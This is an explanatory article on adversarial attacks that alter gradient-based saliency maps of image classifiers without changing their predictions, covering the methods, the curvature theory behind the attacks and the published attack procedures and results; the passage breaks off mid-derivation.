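# Adversarial attacks on gradient-based saliency maps and the insertion metric as a measure of robustness

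## What is a gradient-based saliency map, and what counts as an attack on it?

A saliency map is an array that scores each pixel of an image by its importance to a classifier's decision. It is usually displayed as a heatmap over the image. A gradient-based map derives these scores from the gradient of the classifier's output, which measures how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. These maps take little compute to produce, but Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that a change too small for a person to notice can produce a very different map without changing the predicted class. A change chosen for that purpose is called an explanation attack.

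### Logits, confidence and gradients

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns one number for each class it knows. To the classifier, $x$ is just a long list of values $x_1, \dots, x_d$, with three of them (red, green, blue) for every pixel of a colour picture. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has $d = 150{,}528$. The raw outputs $f_1(x), f_2(x), \dots$ are the logits. They can take any value, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

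$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

The number $p_c(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in class $c$. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 for cat, dog and fox give confidences of roughly 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

The partial derivative $\partial f_c/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the logit for class $c$ changes as $x_i$ increases and all other inputs stay fixed. The gradient is the vector of all $d$ of these derivatives. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes them in one backward pass.

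One could just as well differentiate the confidence, and the map would come out differently. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, which brought saliency maps to deep networks, used the logit. Their reason came from a sister experiment in which they generated images to maximise a class: an optimiser can raise the confidence in one class merely by pushing the others down. The derivative has the same mixture in it:

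$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c \left( \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

Every class appears on the right-hand side, and the expression shrinks towards zero as $p_c$ approaches one. Papers differ on which to use. Ghorbani and colleagues use the logit, while *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on these methods, allows either. Sarpong and Commey (2026) sensibly put the choice first on their checklist of what studies should report, in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The formulas below use the logit.

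### Five saliency maps

The saliency map of image $x$ is $\phi(x)$, and $\phi_i(x)$ is the score of the $i$-th value of $x$. The class $c$ is normally the one the classifier predicts.

**Plain gradient.** If the classifier were linear, with $f_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the size of each weight would settle how much each pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image the first-order Taylor expansion approximates it, and the weights of that expansion are the gradient. This gives the map of Simonyan and colleagues:

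$$\phi_i(x) = \left| \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

A gradient-based saliency map is meant to rank pixels by how strongly a tiny change in each would move the class score. A colour image has three channels, so each pixel gets three scores, which have to be merged into one. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest, while Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, add up the absolute values. Dropping the sign is also a choice. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that a dark ball on a bright background would have negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, though both are balls. They got clearer maps for photographs by using absolute values.

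The gradient measures how sensitive the network's score is to a tiny change in a pixel. A pixel can contribute a great deal to the score even when the score is no longer sensitive to it, so *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) is using the term loosely when it describes a high-saliency pixel as one the network is "looking at".

**Input times gradient.** Here the map multiplies each derivative by the pixel value itself:

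$$\phi_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input is meant to estimate each pixel's contribution to the score. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For a linear classifier without a bias term, the products add up to the score exactly. However, Smilkov and colleagues noticed that if black has the value 0, the product is always 0 for a black pixel, so the map of a correctly classified black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

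**Integrated gradients.** Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, went after the saturation problem, where the score has flattened out. Their example has a single input and the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the plain gradient map would give no credit at all to the only input there is. Their remedy collects gradients along the straight line from a neutral baseline image $\bar{x}$, often all black, to the actual image:

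$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i} \, dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in output. In general, the scores add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(\bar{x})$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. With an all-black baseline, black pixels still score zero.

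**SmoothGrad.** Smilkov and colleagues watched the derivative for a single pixel while they moved an image a very short way in a random direction. The start and end images looked the same to a human and the model classified every image on the way correctly, yet the derivative swung about sharply. They concluded that a local average would mean more than the value at any one point, and proposed averaging the maps of $n$ noisy copies:

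$$\phi^{\mathrm{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \phi(x + \eta_j), \qquad \eta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

This is meant to reduce the speckle in a map. They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, and they saw little further change beyond about 50 copies. They judged this by eye because they had no ground truth. The $\phi$ on the right can be any of the maps above.

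**Grad-CAM.** Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, leave the pixels and work at the last convolutional layer, where the network holds a stack of small grids, or feature maps, $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each responding to some visual pattern. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get one weight per grid, adds up the grids with those weights, and keeps the positive part:

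$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad \phi(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k \Big)$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. Grad-CAM is meant to show which region of the image supports the class. The result is coarse (14 × 14 cells for VGG, a widely used network), so software stretches it to the size of the image for display.

### How small is a small change?

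Let $\delta$ be the perturbation, a list of $d$ numbers to add to the image, and let $x' = x + \delta$ be the attacked image. (Readers who go on to the literature should watch the prime: Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models*, use $x'$ in this sense, but Sarpong and Commey use it for the baseline of integrated gradients.) To say that $\delta$ is small one needs a norm, a measure of its size. Two are common:

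$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm is ordinary distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. A third measure, L0, counts the changed pixels.

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest norm an attacker may use. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs often rescale that to the range from 0 to 1. On the rescaled values, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8 on the original scale, so a red value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Ghorbani and colleagues use the unscaled values and write the same budget as $\varepsilon = 8$. They chose L-infinity because it tightly limits the change to each individual input.

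A budget can only be interpreted together with its norm. If $\delta$ changes every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by the full 8/255, its L2 norm is about 12.2. An attacker with an L2 budget of 12.2 could instead turn 49 black pixels pure white and leave the rest untouched, which a viewer might well notice. So an L2 budget in one paper can't be compared directly with an L-infinity budget in another.

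### The attack as an optimisation problem

Ghorbani and colleagues hold the network's weights fixed and pose the attack as a search for the worst permissible perturbation:

$$\max_{\delta} \; D\big(\phi(x), \phi(x + \delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad \arg\max_k f_k(x + \delta) = \arg\max_k f_k(x)$$

$D$ measures how far apart two maps are, for instance by counting the pixels that drop out of the top $k$. The first constraint keeps the image looking the same, and the second keeps the predicted class the same, so both maps explain the same class $c$. Ghorbani and colleagues rescale each map so that its scores add up to one before comparing them. Otherwise an attack could succeed just by making the whole map brighter, without changing which pixels matter most. As a control, they also change every pixel by $\pm\varepsilon$ at random. If this noise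 changes the map as much as the attack does, the map is unstable even without an adversary.

An attack can keep the predicted class and still change the classifier's output a lot. Suppose a classifier with two classes gives "malignant" a probability of 95% before the attack and 51% after it. The predicted class is the same, so the attack counts. One could fairly object that the map *ought* to change when the output changes this much.

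Dombrowski and colleagues close off that objection by asking for more. They want the whole output vector to stay nearly constant, and they also want a particular map $\phi^*$ of the attacker's choosing, where the problem above asks only for a different one. In their opening illustration the new map spells out a sentence saying that someone has manipulated the explanation. They minimise

$$\|\phi(x') - \phi^*\|^2 + \gamma \, \|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

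where $\gamma$ sets how much weight the second demand gets. Over 100 images for each saliency method, the predicted class never changed, and the median distance between the output vectors before and after was of the order of 0.001. This loss contains no $\varepsilon$. They checked afterwards that the attacked images still closely resembled the originals.

Reviews tend not to distinguish between the two versions of the constraint. Sarpong and Commey summarise both papers as keeping $f(x + \delta)$ close to $f(x)$. This is accurate for Dombrowski and colleagues but too strong for Ghorbani and colleagues, whose constraint fixes only the label. The difference matters for any measurement based on confidence, such as the insertion score, because confidence can change while the label stays the same.

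### Prediction attacks and tampered models

A prediction attack has the same kind of budget for $\delta$ but reverses the second constraint, so the predicted class of $x + \delta$ must no longer be $c$. This is what most people mean by an adversarial example, and it is the older of the two problems. Resistance to one attack doesn't guarantee resistance to the other, since a classifier could label every nearby image correctly and still produce very different maps for them. Ghorbani and colleagues suspect that explanation attacks may be harder to detect because the label doesn't change. Nielsen and colleagues want a map to stay stable under a small change that preserves the decision, but to change markedly when a prediction attack has flipped it.

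An attacker can also tamper with the model instead of the image. Sarpong and Commey describe work in which researchers trained a model to discriminate on real data while LIME and SHAP, two explanation methods that probe a model with altered inputs, returned innocent-looking explanations. The attacker in that case is whoever built or supplied the model, whereas in an explanation attack the attacker controls only the image and the model has not been tampered with. Dombrowski and colleagues make the same distinction between their work and earlier studies that altered a network's biases or randomised its weights.

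An explanation attack misleads the person who acts on the saliency map. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a classifier that correctly labels a pathology image as malignant, and a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy. If the image were attacked, the diagnosis would still be correct but the map would highlight the wrong tissue, and the doctor, seeing a sound prediction, would have little reason to doubt the map. Jyoti and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chest X-ray from a COVID-19 patient, where an imperceptible perturbation changes the map but leaves the prediction correct. They also show a lung cancer X-ray with added watermarks, which the map highlights. This second case is different because the watermarks are visible, and if the classifier does rely on them, as Jyoti and colleagues infer, then the map is right and the fault lies with the classifier.

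## Why can a saliency map change when the prediction does not?

The prediction depends on the value of the classifier's output, while a gradient-based saliency map depends on the slope of that output. The slope can change a lot over a distance in which the value hardly changes. Someone walking across a corrugated roof stays at nearly the same height, but the surface underfoot goes from steep to flat and back every few centimetres. Explanation attacks exploit similar ripples in the classifier's output.

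### What a small step does to the output and to the gradient

Let $f$ stand for the logit of the predicted class. For a small perturbation $\delta$, first-order Taylor expansions give both the new output and the new gradient:

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta, \qquad \nabla f(x+\delta) \approx \nabla f(x) + H\delta$$

Here $H$ is the input Hessian, the $d \times d$ matrix of second derivatives $H_{ij} = \partial^2 f/\partial x_i\,\partial x_j$. It describes the input curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the input changes.

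To first order, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the output by $\nabla f \cdot \delta$, which is zero when $\delta$ is perpendicular to the gradient. It changes the gradient by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian. Because $H$ is symmetric, it has $d$ mutually perpendicular directions (eigenvectors) that it only stretches or flips, each by its own factor (eigenvalue). Suppose an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue $\lambda$ is perpendicular to the gradient. A step of length $r$ along it changes the gradient by a vector of length $|\lambda| r$ but, to first order, does not change the output.

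The output still changes slightly, because the second-order term in its expansion is $\tfrac12 \delta^\top H \delta = \tfrac12\lambda r^2$. If $\lambda = 100$, $r = 0.01$ and the gradient has length 1, the step turns the gradient by 45 degrees and changes the output by about 0.005. Halving the step halves the change in the gradient but cuts the change in the output to a quarter, so smaller steps change the gradient more relative to the output.

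In a linear model, the Hessian $H$ is zero, so the gradient is the same at every input. Ghorbani and colleagues use this case to show that attacks on the plain gradient map require some non-linearity. Attacks on the prediction, however, also work on linear models with many input dimensions.

### An illustration with two pixels

The following function is invented for illustration and has only two inputs:

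$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.01\,\sin(1000\,x_1) + x_2$$

The gradient of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + 0.01\sin(1000x_1)$ is $(10\cos(1000x_1),\ 1)$. At $x_1 = 0$ this equals $(10, 1)$, so a plain gradient map ranks the first pixel far above the second. Increasing $x_1$ from 0 to 0.00157 raises $f$ by only about 0.01, but it changes the gradient to about $(0, 1)$, which reverses the ranking. An attacker who also lowers $x_2$ by 0.01 brings $f$ back to about its old value without changing the gradient.

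The example also shows where the first-order account runs out. The only non-zero entry of $H$ is $-10{,}000\,\sin(1000x_1)$, which is 0 at the starting point, so $H\delta$ predicts no change in the gradient at all. The exact change adds up the curvature along the whole step:

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 H(x + t\delta)\,\delta\; dt$$

For the move in $x_1$, the first component of this integral is $-10$, so a Hessian measured only at the original image can miss curvature very close by. The move is almost parallel to the gradient, but the output stays nearly constant because the ripple is only 0.01 high. A step perpendicular to the gradient can also keep the output nearly constant.

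### Why many inputs make the attack easier

Ghorbani and colleagues study the effect of dimension on a single neuron, $f(x) = g(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $g$ a smooth non-linear function. Its gradient is $g'(w\cdot x)\,w$. To first order, a perturbation changes every pixel's score by the same proportion:

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla f)_i} = \frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\; w\cdot\delta$$

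Under an L-infinity bound $\varepsilon$, the attacker maximises $w \cdot \delta$ by moving each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The product is then $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If $w$ has length 1 and its weights are all of equal size, that sum is $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 for a 32 × 32 colour image and about 388 for a 224 × 224 one. The same invisible change to each pixel therefore makes $w \cdot \delta$ seven times as large on the larger image.

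The growth comes from the L-infinity budget, which lets the attacker change every pixel at once. With a fixed L2 budget, $w\cdot\delta$ can't exceed the length of $w$ times the length of $\delta$, whatever the dimension. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that $w$ and $x$ both have fixed L2 length. Taken literally, that would shrink each pixel value as $d$ grows, and a perturbation that looks the same to a viewer would shrink with it. The argument works better if the pixel values keep their scale. Positive and negative terms in $w \cdot x$ then tend to cancel, while the attacker chooses $\delta$ so that every term of $w\cdot\delta$ has the same sign.

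Ghorbani and colleagues found smaller effects on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, than on ImageNet, a much larger collection of bigger images in 1,000 classes. They interpreted this as consistent with their analysis, but they used a different network for each collection, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of input dimension.

A single neuron has a more basic limitation as a model of the attack. Its gradient always points along $w$, so a perturbation multiplies all the scores by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. If the map is rescaled to sum to one, as Ghorbani and colleagues do, the perturbation doesn't change it at all. They acknowledge a related difficulty, which is that the same direction is best for attacking both this network's map and its prediction, so one can't disturb the map without also disturbing the prediction.

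With several neurons, the attacker can change how much each contributes to the gradient. Ghorbani and colleagues work through a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = \sum_j v_j\, g(w_j \cdot x)$, whose weight vectors $w_j$ are perpendicular to one another. Its derivatives are

$$\nabla f = \sum_j v_j\, g'(w_j\cdot x)\, w_j, \qquad H = \sum_j v_j\, g''(w_j\cdot x)\, w_j w_j^\top$$

The gradient changes most along the weight vector of a single neuron, the one with the largest value of $|v_j\,g''(w_j\cdot x)|\,\|w_j\|^2$. The gradient is a weighted sum of all the neurons' weight vectors. If 100 neurons contributed equally to it, the angle between the gradient and that one weight vector would be about 84 degrees. A step along that vector would barely change the output, but it would change the neuron's contribution to the saliency map and therefore the ranking of the pixels.

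A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 dimensions, so an attacker also has many ways to change it with little effect on the prediction. Keeping one logit constant to first order rules out only one direction of change, and keeping all 1,000 logits of an ImageNet classifier constant rules out at most 1,000.

### Kinks in ReLU networks

Many image classifiers use ReLU, which makes their logits piecewise linear. The space of images divides into a huge number of regions, and the logit is a linear function of the input within each one. $H$ is therefore zero and the gradient is constant inside a region, but the gradient jumps at the border between regions.

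A small illustrative function, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, equals the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$ when pixel values are never negative. At $(0.501,\ 0.500)$ the output is 0.501 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. At $(0.500,\ 0.501)$ the output is the same, but the gradient is $(0, 1)$. Crossing the kink at $x_1 = x_2$ has moved all the importance in the saliency map from one pixel to the other. A deep network has many such kinks, and Ghorbani and colleagues point out that images close to one are especially fragile.

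The Hessian formulas don't apply directly at a kink, so theorists round it off. They replace ReLU with the softplus function,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

which follows ReLU closely when $\beta$ is large. Its slope rises from 0 to 1 over a band whose width is proportional to $1/\beta$, and its second derivative peaks at $\beta/4$. Raising $\beta$ squeezes the same change of slope into a narrower band. In the limit the band has no width and the curvature is infinite. Attackers use the same replacement while they compute a perturbation.

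One can also get a non-zero Hessian without touching the network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, differentiate the negative log-probability of the class instead of its logit. With $p_k$ for the confidence in class $k$, that gradient is

$$\nabla(-\log p_c) = \sum_{k \ne c} p_k\,(\nabla f_k - \nabla f_c)$$

Inside a linear region, the logit gradients on the right are constant, but the confidences $p_k$ still vary with the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues split the Hessian into a part due to the softmax and a part due to the curvature of the logits. In a ReLU network, only the softmax part remains inside a linear region. Its effect on the map depends on the number of classes. With two classes, the sum has a single term, so within a region the gradient can change only in size. With three or more, its direction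 can also change as the probabilities of the other classes change.

### The angle between the two most damaging directions

If the direction that most disturbs the map usually coincided with the direction that most disturbs the output, an explanation attack would tend to change the prediction too. Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the two directions coincide on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they computed the gradient of the class score, which is the direction of steepest change in the output, and the first right singular vector of $H$, which is the direction in which a small step changes the gradient most. They measured the angle between the two and found that they were generally orthogonal.

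The network had six convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. For this experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues replaced its ReLUs with softplus and retrained it. Its accuracy was 73 per cent with either activation function. The result therefore concerns a smooth network, and it applies to very small steps from the original image.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and two random directions in a space of that size nearly always meet at close to 90 degrees, with a typical deviation of about one degree. The measured right angle therefore suggests that the direction that damages the map and the direction that changes the output are unrelated, not that a special mechanism sets them at right angles. This is enough to explain how the map can change when the prediction does not, because an attacker only needs a direction that damages the map and has little effect on the output.

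### The curvature of the constant-output surface

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same phenomenon geometrically, which lets them treat a whole step instead of an approximation at one point. Collect all the images that give the same output as $x$:

$$S = \{\, z : f(z) = f(x) \,\}$$

With two pixels, $S$ is a curve, like a contour line on a hiking map. With $d$ pixel values, it is a surface of $d - 1$ dimensions. The gradient is perpendicular to $S$ at every point, just as the steepest way up a hill is perpendicular to the contours. An attack that keeps the output constant moves the image along $S$, and the saliency map changes because the gradient's direction changes. Dombrowski and colleagues rescale the gradient to length 1 and call it $n(x) = \nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$. Rescaling doesn't affect the relative importance of the pixels. If the gradient turns by an angle $\alpha$, then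 $n$ changes by $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, which is at most 2.

The speed at which $n$ turns depends on how tightly the surface bends. At each point $S$ has $d - 1$ principal curvatures, which are the rates of turning per unit of distance along $d - 1$ perpendicular directions within the surface. On a sphere of radius $R$ they all have size $1/R$, so a small ball bends more tightly than a large one. The other ingredient is the geodesic distance $d_g$, the length of the shortest route between two points that stays on the surface. For two images $p$ and $p_0$ on $S$, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

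$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta K\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature of largest absolute value anywhere on the surface near $p$, $\beta$ is the softplus parameter, and $K$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights.

The theorem assumes that the network uses softplus and that the map is the plain gradient with its length set to 1. Both images must give exactly the same output and lie within a small ball around $p$. The part of $S$ inside that ball must be connected, since otherwise there might be no route between the images. The length of the gradient must also stay above some positive number $m$ throughout that part of $S$. Otherwise, the gradient's direction could change sharply where the output is nearly flat.

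The proof takes four steps:

1. Differentiating the network twice, layer by layer, gives a ceiling on the size of $H$ that is proportional to $\beta$ and otherwise depends on the weights.
2. The bending of $S$ in any pair of directions along the surface equals, up to sign, the corresponding entry of $H$ divided by the length of the gradient.
3. Since the gradient is never shorter than $m$, no principal curvature can exceed the ceiling on $H$ divided by $m$.
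4. Along the route from $p_0$ to $p$ the perpendicular turns at most at the rate $|\lambda_{\max}|$, so its total change is at most that rate times the length of the route.

Dombrowski and colleagues draw two lessons from the result. First, lowering $\beta$ lowers the upper bound on how much the map can change, which is the basis for smoothing as a defence. Second, two images can be much farther apart along a folded surface than in a straight line, so images that look almost identical may be far apart on $S$. In the two-pixel illustration, the contour line folds into a wave, and one full wave spans 0.0063 in a straight line but about 0.041 along the curve.

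If an attack changes the map a lot while the output stays constant, the bound implies that the surface bends sharply somewhere nearby or that the route along it is long. Curvature is in that sense a necessary part of the explanation, but the bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that a highly curved network will have an unstable map.

However, the guarantee from this bound can be very loose. In the two-pixel illustration, the contour reaches a curvature of 10,000, and the route from the starting point to the point with the same output and gradient $(0, 1)$ is about 0.0102 long. The first inequality therefore allows $n$ to change by up to 102, but it actually changes by 1.34 and can never change by more than 2. For ReLU networks, which Dombrowski and colleagues attacked in their experiments, $\beta$ is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

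*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) extends the ceiling on $H$ to any fully connected network whose activation function has bounded derivatives, $|\sigma'| \le s_1$ and $|\sigma''| \le s_2$. The size of a matrix is measured here by its Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the network has $L$ layers and $A_m$ is the product of the norms of the first $m$ weight matrices, then

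$$\|H\|_F \;\le\; s_2\, A_L \sum_{m=1}^{L} s_1^{\,L+m-2} A_m$$

Smaller weights lower the ceiling, which motivates one of the training methods meant to stabilise maps. The products grow quickly with depth. With three layers of norm 10 and softplus at $\beta = 1$, the ceiling is already 277,500. If the gradient's length is at least 1, the bound on $n$ is then below 2 only for routes shorter than about 0.000007.

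Integrated gradients respond to curvature too, but less directly. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compare the two methods on a single neuron $g(w \cdot x)$. For the plain gradient they bound the change in the map by

$$\sup|g''|\;\|w\|^2\,\|\delta\|$$

and for integrated gradients with baseline $\bar{x}$ by

$$\Big( \sup|g'|\;\|w\| \;+\; \tfrac12 \sup|g''|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x - \bar{x}\| \Big)\,\|\delta\|$$

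The term with $g'$ appears because the method multiplies the average gradient by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so the scores change with the pixel values even when the model is linear. The factor of ½ comes from averaging along the line from the baseline to the image. Moving the image by $\delta$ moves a point a quarter of the way along by $\delta/4$ and leaves the baseline where it is, so the mean shift is $\delta/2$. A large distance $\|x - \bar{x}\|$ needn't make the map less stable in relative terms, because each score is also a multiple of its pixel's distance from the baseline. In the experiments of Ghorbani and colleagues, integrated gradients were more robust than the other two methods they attacked, but still vulnerable.

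### Is the map at fault, or the network?

In the two-pixel illustration, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 10 at one point and 0 at the other, so both maps are correct. A method that returned $(10, 1)$ at both points would give a false derivative at one of them. On this view, a successful explanation attack shows that the network's gradient changes abruptly between images that look the same.

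Ghorbani and colleagues urge caution, especially when someone reads meaning into single pixels or small groups of them. They don't conclude that the interpretation methods are broken, and argue that these attacks don't make interpretations meaningless, just as attacks on predictions don't make neural networks useless. Dombrowski and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the network and call the curvature of its decision function "one important culprit".

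The remed ​ies in these papers don't target the component that each paper focuses on as the source of the problem. Dombrowski and colleagues leave the network unchanged and smooth the map. Ghorbani and colleagues say that their focus is the interpretation method, but they sketch in an appendix how one might train a network with a more stable gradient. One can address curvature by changing either the network or the interpretation method, so this isn't a contradiction, but it suggests that asking which one is "broken" may not settle much.

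The case against the maps rests on how people use them. In the pathology example of Ghorbani and colleagues, the clinician might treat the highlighted region or look for similar features in other patients. Both uses depend on the explanation holding for more than one exact array of pixel values. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore require a reliable map to be robust, meaning that a small perturbation of the input should not change the map much. Bhusal and colleagues list stability among the requirements for a trustworthy map, along with sparsity and faithfulness. A map is faithful if the features it highlights are the ones the model actually uses.

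This reply is persuasive. In the illustration, the whole reversal takes a change of 0.00157 in $x_1$. If $x_1$ is a pixel value between 0 and 1, an ordinary image file stores it in steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039, so it would round the change away. The ranking then depends on a difference that the file can't record, and it's hard to see how such a ranking could help anyone understand a photograph.

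The original map is also arguably the worse of the two. Moving $x_1$ any distance changes $f$ by at most 0.02, while moving $x_2$ from 0 to 1 changes $f$ by 1. The second pixel therefore matters more for all but minute adjustments, and the attack made the map rank it first. Averaging the signed gradient over a neighbourhood several ripples wide would give roughly $(0, 1)$ at both points. Such a map would be stable, but it would describe the response over a region, whose size somebody has to choose, instead of at a single point.

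An engineer checking a classifier may want to know that its gradient changes sharply between indistinguishable images. For that engineer, the erratic saliency map is accurate and useful, and a smoothed one would conceal those changes. But anyone who uses the same map to show a clinician which tissue the diagnosis rests on is also making a claim about neighbouring images, which a derivative at a single point can't support.

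## How are perturbations that change only the saliency map computed?

Most explanation attacks alter an image in small steps. At each step, the attack computes which tiny change to the pixels would alter the saliency map most, then applies it, repeating this for a fixed number of steps. Ghorbani and colleagues described the standard version, and later attacks mostly vary its objective or how it finds the direction of each step.

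### Three things to maximise

The program needs an objective that responds to small changes. The number of pixels that drop out of the top $k$ does not, since it stays constant until two pixels swap places and then jumps. Ghorbani and colleagues use smoother objectives, computed on maps whose scores add up to one:

- **Top-k attack:** $D = -\sum_{i \in B} \phi_i(x')$, where $B$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked pixels in the original map. Raising $D$ drains importance from those pixels.
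- **Mass-centre attack:** $D = \|C(x') - C(x)\|_2$, where $C$ is the average pixel position, weighted by the saliency scores. Raising $D$ moves the bulk of the map across the image.
- **Targeted attack:** $D = \sum_{i \in A} \phi_i(x')$, where $A$ is a region the attacker picks. Raising $D$ gathers importance there.

For example, an attack might change the scores in a hypothetical map of four pixels in a row from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3. The combined share of the two pixels that originally ranked highest falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and the centre of mass moves from position 2.0 to 2.8. If the attacker had chosen the fourth pixel as the target region, its share would have risen from 0.1 to 0.3.

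The top-k objective is only a proxy for the change in ranking. Scores of 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20 would also improve the objective, because the top two scores now sum to 0.56, but the order of the pixels would be unchanged.

### The climb

The procedure is the same for all three objectives:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to every pixel value, and move each value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction of that gradient's sign: $x' \leftarrow x' + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} D)$.
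3. Clip any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original.
4. After $P$ rounds, look through all the images visited on the way, discard those with a different predicted class, and return the one with the largest $D$.

The signed step suits an L-infinity budget because the attacker gains most by moving every value by the full amount, as with the single neuron earlier. Ghorbani and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.5$ and $P = 300$, with pixel values from 0 to 255. With $\varepsilon = 8$, a red value of 100 that rises at every step reaches 108 after 16 steps. The next step would take it to 108.5, but clipping returns it to 108. The remaining steps can still move values from one end of their allowed range to the other.

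Under an L2 budget, the best short step instead points along the gradient itself, and the projection scales down the whole perturbation when it is too long. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) extended the attack to L2 in this way to train networks against it.

The search does not constrain the predicted class while it runs. It may pass through images that the model assigns to another class and then return to the original one. The predicted class matters only in the last step, when the program selects the final image. The search also does not penalize changes in confidence, but Ghorbani and colleagues found that the attacks did not significantly change the confidence of the predictions.

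The mass-centre attack has to begin by perturbing the image slightly in some direction. At the original image, $C(x')$ and $C(x)$ coincide, so $D$ is zero and has a kink where its gradient is undefined. Depending on the software, a first gradient step from that point either produces an error or leaves the image unchanged.

### What the attacks did

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the saliency maps of SqueezeNet, a small pre-trained network, on 512 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients with 100 steps, and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels. They ran the same attacks on their own CIFAR-10 network. They also tested Deep Taylor Decomposition, which does not use gradients directly, on 100 ImageNet images.

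Random noise alone changed the saliency maps substantially. Under the random-sign control with $\varepsilon = 8$, the maps of the original and noisy images shared on average less than 30 per cent of their 1,000 highest-ranked pixels, for all three methods. Two unrelated rankings of a 224 × 224 image would share about 2 per cent. The top-k and mass-centre attacks were about equally effective, and both were far more effective than the noise, on this measure and on rank correlation, which compares the order of all the pixels.

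More than 70 points of the lost overlap come from noise that needs no knowledge of the network, so the adversary accounts for only part of the loss. The displacement of the map's centre of mass separates noise from attack more clearly. Random-sign noise disturbed small pockets of the map but left its overall shape largely unchanged, while the mass-centre attack shifted the map. Of the three measures Ghorbani and colleagues tried, this displacement agreed best with how different the maps looked to a person, and by this measure the mass-centre attack had a larger effect than the top-k attack.

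They give no average for the targeted attack, because each image needs its own target region. Their main example is a photograph of a trailer truck. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the attack moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck, and the network still classified the image as a trailer truck.

### Why the climb stalls on a ReLU network

Step 2 needs the gradient of $D$, and $D$ depends on a map that is itself made of gradients. For the plain gradient map, write $g = \nabla f(x)$. The chain rule gives

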